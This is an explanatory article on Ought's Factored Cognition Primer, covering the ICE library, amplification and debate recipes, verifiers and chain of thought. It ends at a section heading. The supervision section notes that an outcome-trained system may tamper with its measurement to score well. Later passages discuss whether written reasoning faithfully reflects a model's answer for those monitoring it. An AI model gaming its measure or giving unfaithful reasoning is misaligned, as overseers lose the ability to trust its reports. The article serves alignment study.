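# Ought's Factored Cognition Primer: learning task decomposition by writing language-model programs

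## What the Primer is and the research it came from

The *Factored Cognition Primer* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller, Justin Reppert and Luke Stebbing, is a free online tutorial on writing short Python programs that call a language model many times and combine the results. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, is a system that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The three authors worked at Ought, a small nonprofit research lab, which released the tutorial in September 2022 together with the Python library it runs on, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE).

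The reader is meant to work through the Primer at a keyboard. The first program only prints "Hello world!", and the next sends a question to a model and prints the answer. Later programs stage a debate between two agents, answer questions about a research paper, split a question into subquestions, and check whether an answer is right. The chapters give complete code with sample output, and most end in exercises. Ought offered to comment on solutions that readers sent in.

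In the Primer, a *recipe* is a program that describes how to break down a task, and an *agent* is whatever carries out one step of a recipe. The agent is usually a language model, but a recipe can also run in a mode where the reader answers each question instead. This mode has a precedent, since Ought spent its first years trying the method on people.

### Breaking a question into pieces

*Factored cognition* means breaking a reasoning task into many small, mostly independent tasks and combining their results. Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session held in August 2022, gives the example of someone reading a medical trial who wants to know whether it was double-blind. That depends on whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. Whether the participants were blinded depends in part on whether there was a placebo, which one can find out by asking of each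 paragraph in the paper, "Does this paragraph state there was a placebo?" A model can answer this question without seeing the rest of the paper, and a person can check the answer in seconds.

The project's ambition is much broader than reading trials. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's home page, describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate tasks to 100 very fast copies of themselves, each of which also gets 15 minutes. If every copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, the second level has 10,000 assistants, none of whom has thought for more than 15 minutes. The question is what such a tree of workers could do and what it could not.

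In a May 2018 talk, Ought (2018) pointed out that workers passing small messages can imitate an interpreter for a programming language, so the tree can in principle run any algorithm. If it fails on a problem, it must be because nobody working in short stints could come up with the right program. Whether people can do this is an empirical question, which Ought set out to test.

### Supervising the steps or the result

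Ought cared about the question because of its view about how to make AI systems safe. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), the main text of the April essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from *outcome-based* to *process-based*. Developers optimize an outcome-based system end to end and supervise only its final results. They build a process-based system out of steps that people can understand, with direct supervision of each step.

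MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi on its own, is an example of the outcome-based end. One of its three neural networks looks like a model of the world, since it maps a state and an action to the next state. But training tunes all three together to maximize reward, so that network need not represent the game in terms a person would recognize. Ought's example of the other end is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had never launched that telescope before, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

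Most real systems fall somewhere between process-based and outcome-based. A question-answering system is process-based if it uses separate networks to write search queries, extract passages and summarize them, each trained on human demonstrations. It becomes more outcome-based if its developers instead train the query-writing network to produce whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers.

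Ought gave two reasons for preferring process to outcomes. The first is practical, because many important tasks have no outcomes to train on. A company can measure within an hour whether a video kept people watching, but waiting 30 years to grade a forecast is impractical. The second is safety. A system trained on outcomes learns to score well on a measure that is always a stand-in for what people want, and that only imperfectly separates "things seem good" from "things are good". For a capable enough system, tampering with the measurement may be the easiest way to get a high score. There is less room for this if people understand what each component does and why it should do it well. Small components with little hidden memory also have fewer places where information could be hidden. In the AMA, Ought called this "interpretability-by-construction".

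This argument is reasonable, but it is based on how the systems are designed and has no measurements behind it. Ought concedes in the essay that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and abandoned them for that reason. The Primer's recipes are also only partly transparent. Each step calls a model like GPT-3, whose inner workings came out of end-to-end training, so the individual steps remain opaque even though readers can inspect the recipe. The hope is that the steps are small enough for this to matter less.

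### Amplification, and the half the Primer leaves out

The tree of copies comes from a proposal for training AI. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, began with the problem that training requires some signal of what counts as good performance, and for tasks such as setting economic policy no person can supply one. Their solution, iterated amplification, builds the signal up from easier questions. It involves a human expert H and a model X:

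1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion that would help. X answers it. After a fixed number of such rounds, H uses the subanswers to write an answer A. The paper calls the combined system Amplify^H(X).
2. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, learning to produce in one go what H and several copies of X produced together.
3. The cycle repeats with the improved X as the assistant.

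Each round aims to make X_{n+1} ≈ Amplify^H(X_n), where X_n is the model after n rounds. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone and X learns to answer only the questions H can answer without help. Once X can answer those, H can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and X then learns to answer the harder ones too. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. A second model learns to imitate H's part, so the human does not have to be present for every example.

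Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one, the model is given a permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 64 and must compute where x ends up after k applications. Such questions can be split into smaller ones. To find σ^64(x), first find y = σ^32(x), then σ^32(y). The model learned all five tasks nearly as fast as one trained directly on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to decompose a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written algorithm took the place of the human. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

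The Primer covers only step 1. In its amplification recipe, a model generates subquestions, answers them, and uses the answers as background for the original question. A *depth* setting limits the number of layers of subquestions. The Primer never trains a model, so a run doesn't change GPT-3's capabilities.

Omitting training makes the method more expensive but keeps its steps visible. In the 2018 talk, Ought accepted exponentially large trees because nobody planned to run them; a trained model would eventually stand in for whole branches. A reader of the Primer does run the tree and pays for every call. But Christiano and colleagues note that a trained model may solve the task in a completely different way from the decomposition it learned from. Training can therefore lose the visible chain of steps that Ought valued in process-based systems.

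### From people to language models

Ought's early experiments put people at the nodes of the tree. By the end of 2018, it had run seven one-hour sessions with a web app called Mosaic, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations (Ought, 2018). In most sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

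A second experiment, Relay, did not use a tree. Programmers worked on a mathematical puzzle one after another, for ten minutes each, and left notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they solved four of the 40 problems in 281 attempts. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone even with unlimited time, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to decomposition.

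During 2019 Ought shifted from breaking down tasks to breaking down evaluation, as Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes. Experts would produce the work, and people with very little context would check it piece by piece. Ought published the main result in January 2020 in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At depth 0 they saw only the claim, at depth 1 the claim with quotations, and at depth 2 one step in a longer argument that went from quotations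 to subclaims to the claim. A claim was accepted only if every step passed.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analyzed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. With the settings that caught the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%, the results were these (the depth 0 and depth 1 counts include two further arguments):

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
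| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision (accepted claims that were true) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall (true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People who saw only fragments could therefore tell some good arguments from bad ones, but the figures don't support much more than that. Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51 at depth 2. Ought chose the settings separately for each depth after seeing the data, and they greatly affected the results. With a different rule for pooling the judges' estimates, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 0.55. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. The most important comparison for factored cognition is whether a deeper tree does better than a shallow one. Here the difference was roughly one argument, and some depth-2 judges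 had seen more text. Ought said that the results did not show a difference between depths 1 and 2.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations used the words "rich kids" and "brats" for the characters, which fit teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would have known the characters were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were scattered, so no short quotation could show them to a judge.

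Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019. In the AMA, Ought said that choosing a task had been about as hard as designing the mechanism. When an experiment failed, nobody could tell whether the cause was decomposition or the choice of film reviews. Its next project was a product, Elicit, which Ought first built for people making forecasts. In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3. Byun and Stuhlmüller of Ought recount that it could do many tasks without specific training for them. GPT-3 could do the work at any node of the tree and, unlike human participants, never had to be scheduled. Ought began adding GPT-3 to Elicit that year, and Elicit grew into an assistant for reading scientific papers. When Ought released the Primer and ICE, it said it wanted to make it easier for others to contribute to process-based supervision.

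### Can the problems be split at all?

The main objection to factored cognition is that many problems cannot be divided among workers who lack the full context. Critics argued this forcefully in 2022, shortly before the Primer appeared. They said that companies have every incentive to split mental work into clean pieces but are mostly bad at it, even when the staff are honest and trying to help. A business owner who knows contract law, they argued, will usually draft a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because so much gets lost between the two. They thought Relay had the same problem, with people spending their ten minutes catching up on the notes. They added that a safety strategy built on decomposition needs nearly every problem to be divisible, since one subproblem that can't be split can block every problem that depends on it.

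Ought had anticipated a version of this in the 2018 talk. Stuhlmüller, who gave the talk, said that problems are especially challenging when they depend on concepts people learn over a long time, like an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. He said he was not sure how to handle them.

Defenders of the approach replied that a tree of identical models differs from a company in three important ways. The copies have no rival interests. A good protocol for working together only has to be developed once for all the copies, whereas a firm must train each new employee. And the tree can grow far larger than any human organization. The critics found the second point somewhat persuasive but gave the third little weight, because bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow. Some defenders also said they had expected Relay to go badly, because ten minutes is too short to explain anything difficult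 to a stranger.

Ought's answer in the AMA was more modest. It called a critical post "an interesting perspective", admitted to worrying that it might "over-apply the decomposition hammer", and said that part of its research goal was to learn where decomposition is useful, competitive or necessary. Ought thus gave up the claim that every task can be decomposed and left the question to be settled task by task. The same difficulty appears in the Primer's exercises. The amplification recipe prompts the model to write subquestions that "stand alone", so that an agent can answer them without knowing what they are for, but in the first exercise at the end of that chapter, the reader has to pass the original question down as well.

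## How ICE runs a recipe, and how questions are split

The amplification recipe has to pass context to its subquestions because of the way ICE runs programs. A recipe is an ordinary Python file in which most functions are *async*, meaning that Python can do other work while one of them waits for a model to reply. The last line of the file passes one function to `recipe.main`, which runs it and saves a trace. The "Hello world!" program prints a link to its trace above the greeting. In the first exercise, the reader adds a second function and checks whether it appears in the trace. Only async functions appear, because ICE treats ordinary ones as too quick and simple to record.

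### Two ways to call an agent

The second program calls an agent's `complete` method, which sends a prompt and returns the text the agent adds. The prompt contains the question, then the word "Answer" and an opening quotation mark. The program ends the reply at the next quotation mark. The sample question, "What is happening on 9/9/2022?", is about Ought's own calendar, which GPT-3 had no way of knowing. The next version puts a short paragraph about an Ought hackathon above the question, and the model replies that there is a hackathon that day.

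The other method, `classify`, takes a prompt and a list of allowed replies, such as "Yes" and "No", and returns the probability of each. A program can use these probabilities to sort paragraphs or discard answers that fall below a threshold, which would be awkward with free text.

Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* (2022), the guide that comes with the code, specifies that agents keep no memory between subtasks and get no information about the recipe that calls them, so everything a step needs must be in its prompt. In the Primer's debate recipe, for example, two agents, Alice and Bob, argue for eight turns about legalizing drugs. For each turn, the program builds a new prompt with the whole debate so far, replacing the speaker's own name with "You". The code creates two agents, but Stuhlmüller and colleagues point out that this makes no difference, since both are the same model without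 a memory. In the sample run, Alice claims that all drugs have been legal in Portugal since 2001, but Portugal only decriminalized possession for personal use. Bob's reply doesn't challenge the claim, and the mistake goes into every later prompt.

The reader chooses who the agent is by setting a mode when starting the program. In *machine* mode, the default, the agent is usually GPT-3. In *human* mode, the reader types the replies at the command line. *Augmented* mode works the same way but offers the model's reply as a default. Human mode is also useful for checking a recipe. Ought defines a recipe as sound if a person who did each step well, in isolation, would end up with a good overall answer. If the reader can't answer a step from its prompt alone, the recipe has a fault that a better model may not fix.

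### What the trace adds

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), Ought's paper on improving recipes, describes three views of a trace. A tree lists the function calls in the order they ran. A table lets the reader sort and compare all calls to the same function. A side pane shows the inputs, outputs and source code of a single call, and colors the text that the program inserted into the prompt. Ought designed these views for runs with hundreds or thousands of model calls.

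The terminal prints only the final result. In the trace, a learner can read the exact prompt behind each reply, the intermediate answers, and the probabilities the program used to select passages. Reppert and colleagues note that if an answer about a paper is wrong, the trace can show whether the recipe found the wrong section or extracted the wrong answer from the right one.

### Finding the study population

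The Primer's paper-reading recipe is the first one long enough for this to matter. Its sample file, keenan-2018, is the report of a large trial by Keenan, Bailey and colleagues (2018), *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa*, which tested whether giving young children an antibiotic twice a year reduces deaths. The question is "What was the study population?" A prompt for the models of 2022 had room for 2,048 tokens, or roughly 7,000 characters, so the program can't simply paste in the whole paper. Instead it works in four steps:

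1. ICE splits the PDF into paragraphs.
2. For each paragraph, a `classify` call asks whether it answers the question. The program records the probability of "Yes".
3. The program sorts the paragraphs by this probability and keeps the top three.
4. It passes those three to the earlier question-answering recipe as background text.

This design is called select-then-generate. Elicit used a version of it, and Ought later measured where it failed.

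The first paragraph of the paper gets a score of 0.025. It gives the trial's hypothesis, that handing out an antibiotic to preschool children would reduce mortality in parts of sub-Saharan Africa. A person might say that this half answers the question, since it names an age group and a region. The highest of the 13 scores that the Primer prints is only 0.466, so the model rates none of those paragraphs as more likely than not to contain the answer. The low scores don't matter here because the recipe uses only their order. But using only the order also means that the recipe will pick three paragraphs from any paper, including one that never mentions the study population. Unlike Elicit's prompt, the answering prompt doesn't give the model an option to answer that the information is missing.

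The printed answer describes the population as "children 1 to 59 months of age who weighed at least 38". Children in the trial had to weigh at least 3,800 grams to be eligible for treatment, so the answer breaks off in the middle of the number. The Primer does not mention the break, which is easy to miss. A reader who took the figure for 38 pounds or 38 kilograms would be off by a factor of four or more.

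The answer also omits where the trial took place and how large it was. Keenan and colleagues ran it in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania, in 1,533 communities with 190,238 children at the first census. The paragraph that the recipe ranked first gives the number of communities, so the selection step found that figure and the answering step left it out, which can't be seen from the final answer alone.

For a paper with n paragraphs, the recipe makes n + 1 model calls, but the reader waits for only two rounds of replies because the helper function `map_async` sends all the classification calls at once. One of the chapter's exercises suggests ranking paragraphs instead by showing the model two at a time and asking which better answers the question. This may well be more accurate, but comparing every pair in a 60-paragraph paper would take 1,770 calls, while scoring each paragraph once takes 60.

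### Splitting a question about creatine

The amplification chapter drops the paper and starts from a question alone: "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" Creatine is a compound found in meat and fish that many athletes take as a supplement. The program first asks the model for two to five subquestions, then answers each in a separate call. In the sample run there are five:

| Subquestion | The model's answer, in short |
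|---|---|
| "What is creatine?" | An acid that helps supply energy to cells, mostly in muscle |
| "What is cognition?" | The mental process of gaining knowledge |
| "How does creatine affect cognition?" | The evidence is mixed: better memory and reaction time in some studies, no significant effect in others |
| "What are the benefits of creatine on cognition?" | It helps people with Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease, and healthy adults too |
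| "What are the side effects of creatine on cognition?" | Research is inconclusive; creatine may improve cognition or do nothing |

This is not a very good decomposition. Two of the subquestions ask for definitions, and the third nearly restates the original. The fourth assumes there is a benefit, and the model describes one, which contradicts its previous answer that the evidence was mixed. The answer to the fifth doesn't mention any side effects.

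The program then puts the subquestions and their answers above the original question as background and prompts the model for a final answer. At depth 0, with no subquestions, the model's answer is that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. At depth 1, the answer is that the effect is mixed, with gains in memory and reaction time in some studies and none in others, and that it may vary between individuals. At depth 2, where each subquestion gets subquestions of its own, the answer is that the effect is inconclusive and more research is needed.

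The depth-0 answer was wrong about Alzheimer's disease. Taylor (2025), in *Creatine to Augment Bioenergetics in Alzheimer's Disease*, reported an uncontrolled pilot study of 20 patients and wrote that no earlier human studies had been reported. The other two answers are better supported, and "mixed" is a fair summary of the evidence on cognition. Turck, Bohn and colleagues (2024), in *Creatine and improvement in cognitive function*, reviewed the trials for the European Food Safety Authority and concluded that no cause-and-effect relationship had been established. A later review, *Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging*, cites a meta-analysis of 16 trials that found gains in memory but no significant effect on overall cognition.

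Amplification seems to have turned a bad answer into a decent one, but most of the improvement could have come from rewording the question. The depth-1 answer closely follows the model's reply to the subquestion "How does creatine affect cognition?", which came from a single call without any subquestions. The Primer doesn't ask this reworded question many times on its own and compare the results with full amplification, which would be needed to find out whether the other four subquestions contributed anything. It prints one unscored answer per depth for a single question, so the example illustrates how the recipe works but is hardly evidence that depth helps. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 brought no obvious improvement.

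A small flaw in the code makes the comparison even less clear. The final version of the recipe uses the same prompt template at every depth, so a call with no subanswers still includes the instruction to use "the background information above where helpful", even though no background information appears above it. Readers can see this by opening one of these calls in the trace.

A more basic limitation is that every subanswer comes from the same model's memory, since none of the calls looks anything up. If GPT-3 has learned a false claim about creatine, that claim can reappear as "relevant background information", as the claim about Alzheimer's disease did in the answer to the fourth subquestion. The final answer happened to leave it out, but no step in the recipe checks for such errors.

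Splitting a question can still help without outside evidence, because models don't always combine the facts they have. Reppert and colleagues cite Press and colleagues (2022), who found that a model got about 40% of questions wrong even when it answered all the subquestions correctly. Having the model write and answer follow-up questions reduced this failure rate. Amplification is aimed at this kind of failure, but the creatine question isn't a good test of it, because the difficulty there is knowing what the trials found.

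### What each layer costs

Let b be the number of subquestions per question, and C(d) the number of model calls at depth d. At depth 0 the program makes a single call, so C(0) = 1. At any greater depth it makes one call to write the subquestions, runs the whole recipe at depth d − 1 on each of the b subquestions, and makes one more call to write the answer. This gives

C(d) = 2 + b · C(d − 1).

With b = 5, depth 1 takes 2 + 5 · 1 = 7 calls, depth 2 takes 2 + 5 · 7 = 37, and depth 3 takes 2 + 5 · 37 = 187. In closed form, C(d) = b^d + 2(b^d − 1)/(b − 1), so each further layer multiplies the number of calls by roughly b.

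The waiting time grows much more slowly. All the subquestions at one level can run in parallel, so each level adds only two successive rounds, one for writing subquestions and one for combining the answers. Depth d therefore needs 2d + 1 rounds.

| Depth | Calls with 2 subquestions each | Calls with 5 subquestions each | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 37 | 5 |
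| 3 | 22 | 187 | 7 |

In practice the number of calls falls between the two columns, because it depends on how many subquestions the model writes. The code doesn't enforce the limit of five. The count of rounds assumes that the model's provider will accept all the calls at once.

### What the closing exercises repair

The chapter ends with three exercises, each of which addresses a weakness of the recipe.

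The first is to include the original question in the prompt for each subquestion. Without it, the model describes creatine as something that supplies energy mainly to muscles, which is true but not much use to someone asking about the brain. With it, the model could have described what creatine does in the brain. This partly answers critics who doubt that people or models can work well without the full context, but it makes prompts longer and the steps less independent of each other.

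The second exercise is to ask the subquestions one at a time, so that later ones can build on earlier answers. The parallel version writes all five before it has answered any of them. This matters for creatine because Turck and colleagues found that results depended on the dose. Two studies found a short-term effect on working memory at 20 grams a day, and studies with lower doses did not. A researcher who learned that the evidence was mixed would naturally ask about doses next, but the parallel recipe can't choose a question based on an earlier answer. Asking in sequence is slower. If one call picks each subquestion, five subquestions take 11 calls in a row at depth 1 and 61 at depth 2, while the parallel version takes three rounds of calls at depth 1 and five at depth 2.

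The third exercise is to let the model choose between answering a question and asking another subquestion. In the original recipe, every branch goes to the same depth, however easy the question. At depth 2 with five subquestions each, "What is creatine?" and "What is cognition?" together take up 14 of the 37 calls. An adaptive recipe could answer both directly. Stuhlmüller and colleagues ask the reader to find out how deep the model goes without a limit, and don't give an answer. It might never stop, because one of the five subquestions was almost the same as the original question, and a model that keeps splitting that one will keep returning to nearly the same question.

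### When the model writes the decomposition

Even in the adaptive recipe, a person writes the program and the model only fills in the steps. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) has the model write the program too. The system stores a long input text as a variable in a Python session. At the start, the main model sees only basic facts about the text, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on each piece and stores the results. It can look at the output before writing more code.

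One of the largest gains came on OOLONG-Pairs, 20 queries that each require considering nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token text. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. When it could write code in the Python session and call the smaller GPT-5-mini on parts of the text, it scored 58.0. With the session but no calls to other models, it scored 43.9, so much of the gain came from the session. Unlike in the creatine example, extra depth helped, raising the score to 65.5 with two layers and 76.0 with three. Extra depth didn't help the open model Qwen3-Coder, which often made syntax errors in its code.

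Runaway splitting has been a problem in practice. Without a warning in its prompt, Qwen3-Coder tried to call a model on everything and made thousands of calls for basic tasks. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports redundant calls, long delays and sharply higher token use.

Human advice about how to split a problem still helped. Zhang and colleagues tested their system on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many interdependent subproblems. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with the system, but on the mathematics problems the system lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints on how to decompose the problems, it solved 65.6% overall and 32.0% in mathematics.

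## Checking answers, using tools and choosing the next step

The amplification recipe has no step that checks whether a subanswer is true, but other chapters of the Primer offer ways to do this. In one, a second agent argues back; in another, the model grades an answer; and in a third, a program fetches facts or does arithmetic outside the model. The last chapters, which Ought never finished, let the model choose among such methods.

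### A debate without a judge

The debate recipe assigns Alice and Bob their sides on legalizing drugs before the first turn. On each turn, it prompts the agent to win "using reason and evidence" in one or two sentences. After the last turn, the program prints the transcript and stops without choosing a winner.

Alice's strongest argument is Portugal, but she is wrong that all drugs are legal there. According to the *Portugal Country Drug Report 2019* from the EU's drugs agency (EMCDDA), someone caught with less than about ten days' supply for personal use goes before a local commission, which looks into whether they need treatment and can impose penalties. Traffickers face up to 12 years in prison. Alice's claim that drug use has declined among young people in Portugal is doubtful, at least for cannabis. The share of students who had ever tried it rose in the 2003 school survey and has stayed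 roughly level since.

Bob doesn't challenge any of this and replies that even if drug use declines, the number of addicts will increase. Someone who read only the transcript would probably count Portugal as a point for Alice, so any judge added to the debate also needs evidence that the debaters can't make up.

Stuhlmüller and colleagues leave it to the reader, as exercises, to add a judge and to compare the model's verdicts with and without a debate. In a later exercise, in the chapter on research papers, the reader has the debaters quote from a paper in a way they can't fake and checks whether this favors the truth.

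The Primer's debate recipe is based on *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to train AI. Two agents each answer a question, possibly in the same way, and take turns making short statements. A human then picks the winner. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, with the verdict as their reward. After training, users can ask for an answer without running a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best way to win. The Primer's agents get no reward, and one must argue against legalization regardless of the evidence.

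In one of their examples, a weak judge settles a question it could never answer alone. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some huge number x. She must also state how many are below x/2, which splits her total into two counts. If the total is wrong, at least one count is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and so on until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. If x has n binary digits, this takes about n rounds, although there are about 2^n numbers to count. Amplification would have to visit the whole tree of splits, while debate follows one path and relies on the opponent to find the mistake. In theory, with perfect players, a judge limited to polynomial time could decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

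Irving and colleagues tried only a toy version of debate. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels of a handwritten digit that the agents chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could pick misleading pixels but could not change them, whereas Alice could have made up her claim about Portugal.

Recent experiments with people are moderately encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies. Participants were right 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Guessing would score 50%, so debate moved them from below chance to somewhat above it. A single adviser arguing for one answer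 did not help.

The Primer's exercise uses a model as the judge, and results with model judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but if this explanation is right, the exercise is unlikely to work well as written, because GPT-3 would be judging a debate between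 two copies of itself.

### Grading the cookie problem

The chapter on verifiers starts from the idea that recognizing a correct solution is often easier than finding one. The recipe shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses a `classify` call to get the probability of "Yes". This works on easy questions. The model gives 0.995 to the claim that 2 + 2 is 4 and 0.001 to the claim that it is 5.

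The harder test is a problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Beth bakes "4x 2 dozen batches of cookies" in a week, and 16 people share them equally. How many cookies does each person eat? She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies, which is 8 × 12 = 96, so each person eats 96/16 = 6. The Primer has the model grade this solution in three ways: by the answer alone, by the answer with its reasoning, and one step at a time.

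| What the model grades | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| The bare answer, 6 | 0.07 |
| The answer with its reasoning | 0.32 |
| Step 1: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies | 0.76 |
| Step 2: 8 × 12 = 96 cookies | 0.57 |
| Step 3: 96/16 = 6 cookies each | 0.51 |
| Step 4: the final answer is 6 | 0.83 |
| Product of the four steps | 0.18 |

Multiplying the steps may look suspicious, since they clearly depend on one another. But the prompt for each step asks whether it is correct "assuming that the previous steps are correct". Each figure is therefore an estimate of a conditional probability, and the chain rule of probability gives

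P(all four correct) = P(S₁) · P(S₂ | S₁) · P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) · P(S₄ | S₁, S₂, S₃),

where S₁ means that step 1 is correct, and so on. This holds whether or not the steps are independent. If the four figures are calibrated, the argument as a whole has an 18% chance of being correct.

A model is calibrated if about 80% of the steps it rates at 0.8 are correct. One example can't prove that a model is badly calibrated, because even a calibrated model will sometimes give a low score to a correct argument. But there is little reason to doubt these steps. Step 4 only repeats the result of step 3, so it must be correct if step 3 is, yet the model rates it at 0.83. Step 3 is a division that any calculator would confirm, and the model gives it about a 50% chance of being correct. Only step 1 gives the model some reason for doubt, because the problem is oddly worded. The low product shows poor calibration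 and is little evidence against the argument.

In one exercise, Stuhlmüller and colleagues ask how anyone can be confident in an answer if longer arguments get lower scores. Part of the reply is that longer arguments should score lower, because they have more steps that could be wrong. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60. For the product of four steps to reach 0.9, each needs about 0.974, so either the steps have to be simple enough for the checker to be nearly certain of them, or something more reliable than the model has to check them. The product is also only a lower bound on the chance that the answer is right, since a flawed argument can still arrive at the right number.

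Badly calibrated scores could still be useful if wrong steps scored lower than right ones. The first exercise suggests having a model rewrite the wrong steps. In this example, a correct step has the lowest score, so a program that rewrote the lowest-scoring step would replace correct work. The Primer doesn't grade a wrong solution to the cookie problem for comparison, although it prints one in a later chapter.

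### Whether the written reasoning matters

That chapter covers chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The recipe calls the model twice. The first call starts the answer with "Let's think step by step" and collects the reasoning. The second gives the model the question and that reasoning and asks for a short answer. For the cookie problem, the answer is 12.

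The model's reasoning gives 4 × 2 = 8 batches of 24 cookies each, which makes 192 cookies, or 192/16 = 12 per person. It uses the 2 twice, once to get 8 and again to get 24. The rest of the arithmetic is correct, so a verifier that checks each step on the assumption that the earlier ones are right would have to catch the error in the first line. The chapter's exercise is to combine the two recipes. The bare correct answer scored 0.07, so it's far from certain that the verifier would prefer 6 to 12.

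The mistake in the reasoning may not have caused the wrong answer, because the second call also includes the question and the model could have answered it without using the reasoning. Reppert and colleagues explain in an appendix that the reasoning is known to have contributed only if the second call includes no other information from which the model could solve the task. The same problem affects amplification, whose last call includes the original question as well as the subanswers. In both cases, a supervisor could approve every step of the recipe without necessarily having checked what produced the answer.

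The Primer's other example suggests that GPT-3 did use its reasoning, at least sometimes. When asked without reasoning what would happen if Northern California warmed by 5 degrees Fahrenheit, the model answered that there would be more wildfires. With reasoning, its short answer omitted wildfires and listed rain, floods, snowmelt, plants, animals and bacteria, in the same order as the reasoning. The reasoning seems to have made the answer longer and arguably worse.

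Jia and Mu (2026) tested this more directly in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved correctly, changed one step of its written reasoning, and made it continue from there. The Primer asks for the answer in a separate call, but they avoided this because the model could then start over from the question. On GSM8K, the source of the cookie problem, the model followed the planted error to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. In nearly all other cases, it carried on as if the error weren't there. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it followed the error 40.9% of the time.

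Whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends on how hard the task is for that model. Gemma solved 86.5% of the GSM8K problems on its own, while the cookie problem was plainly hard for GPT-3, so its reasoning may well have affected its answer. Jia and Mu see a problem with monitoring models by reading their reasoning. On easy tasks the reasoning may have little to do with the answer, and on hard ones a mistake can spread before anyone steps in.

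Another test is to add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning includes an acknowledgement that the model used it. Jia, Benton and Easley did this with difficult science questions in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. The reasoning included an acknowledgement in 89.4% of these cases for Qwen3-8B, but in only 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Earlier studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

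A learner can run a crude version of these tests in ICE by changing a number in the reasoning before the second call, or by leaving the question out of the second prompt. If the answer doesn't change when the number does, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

### Facts and arithmetic from outside the model

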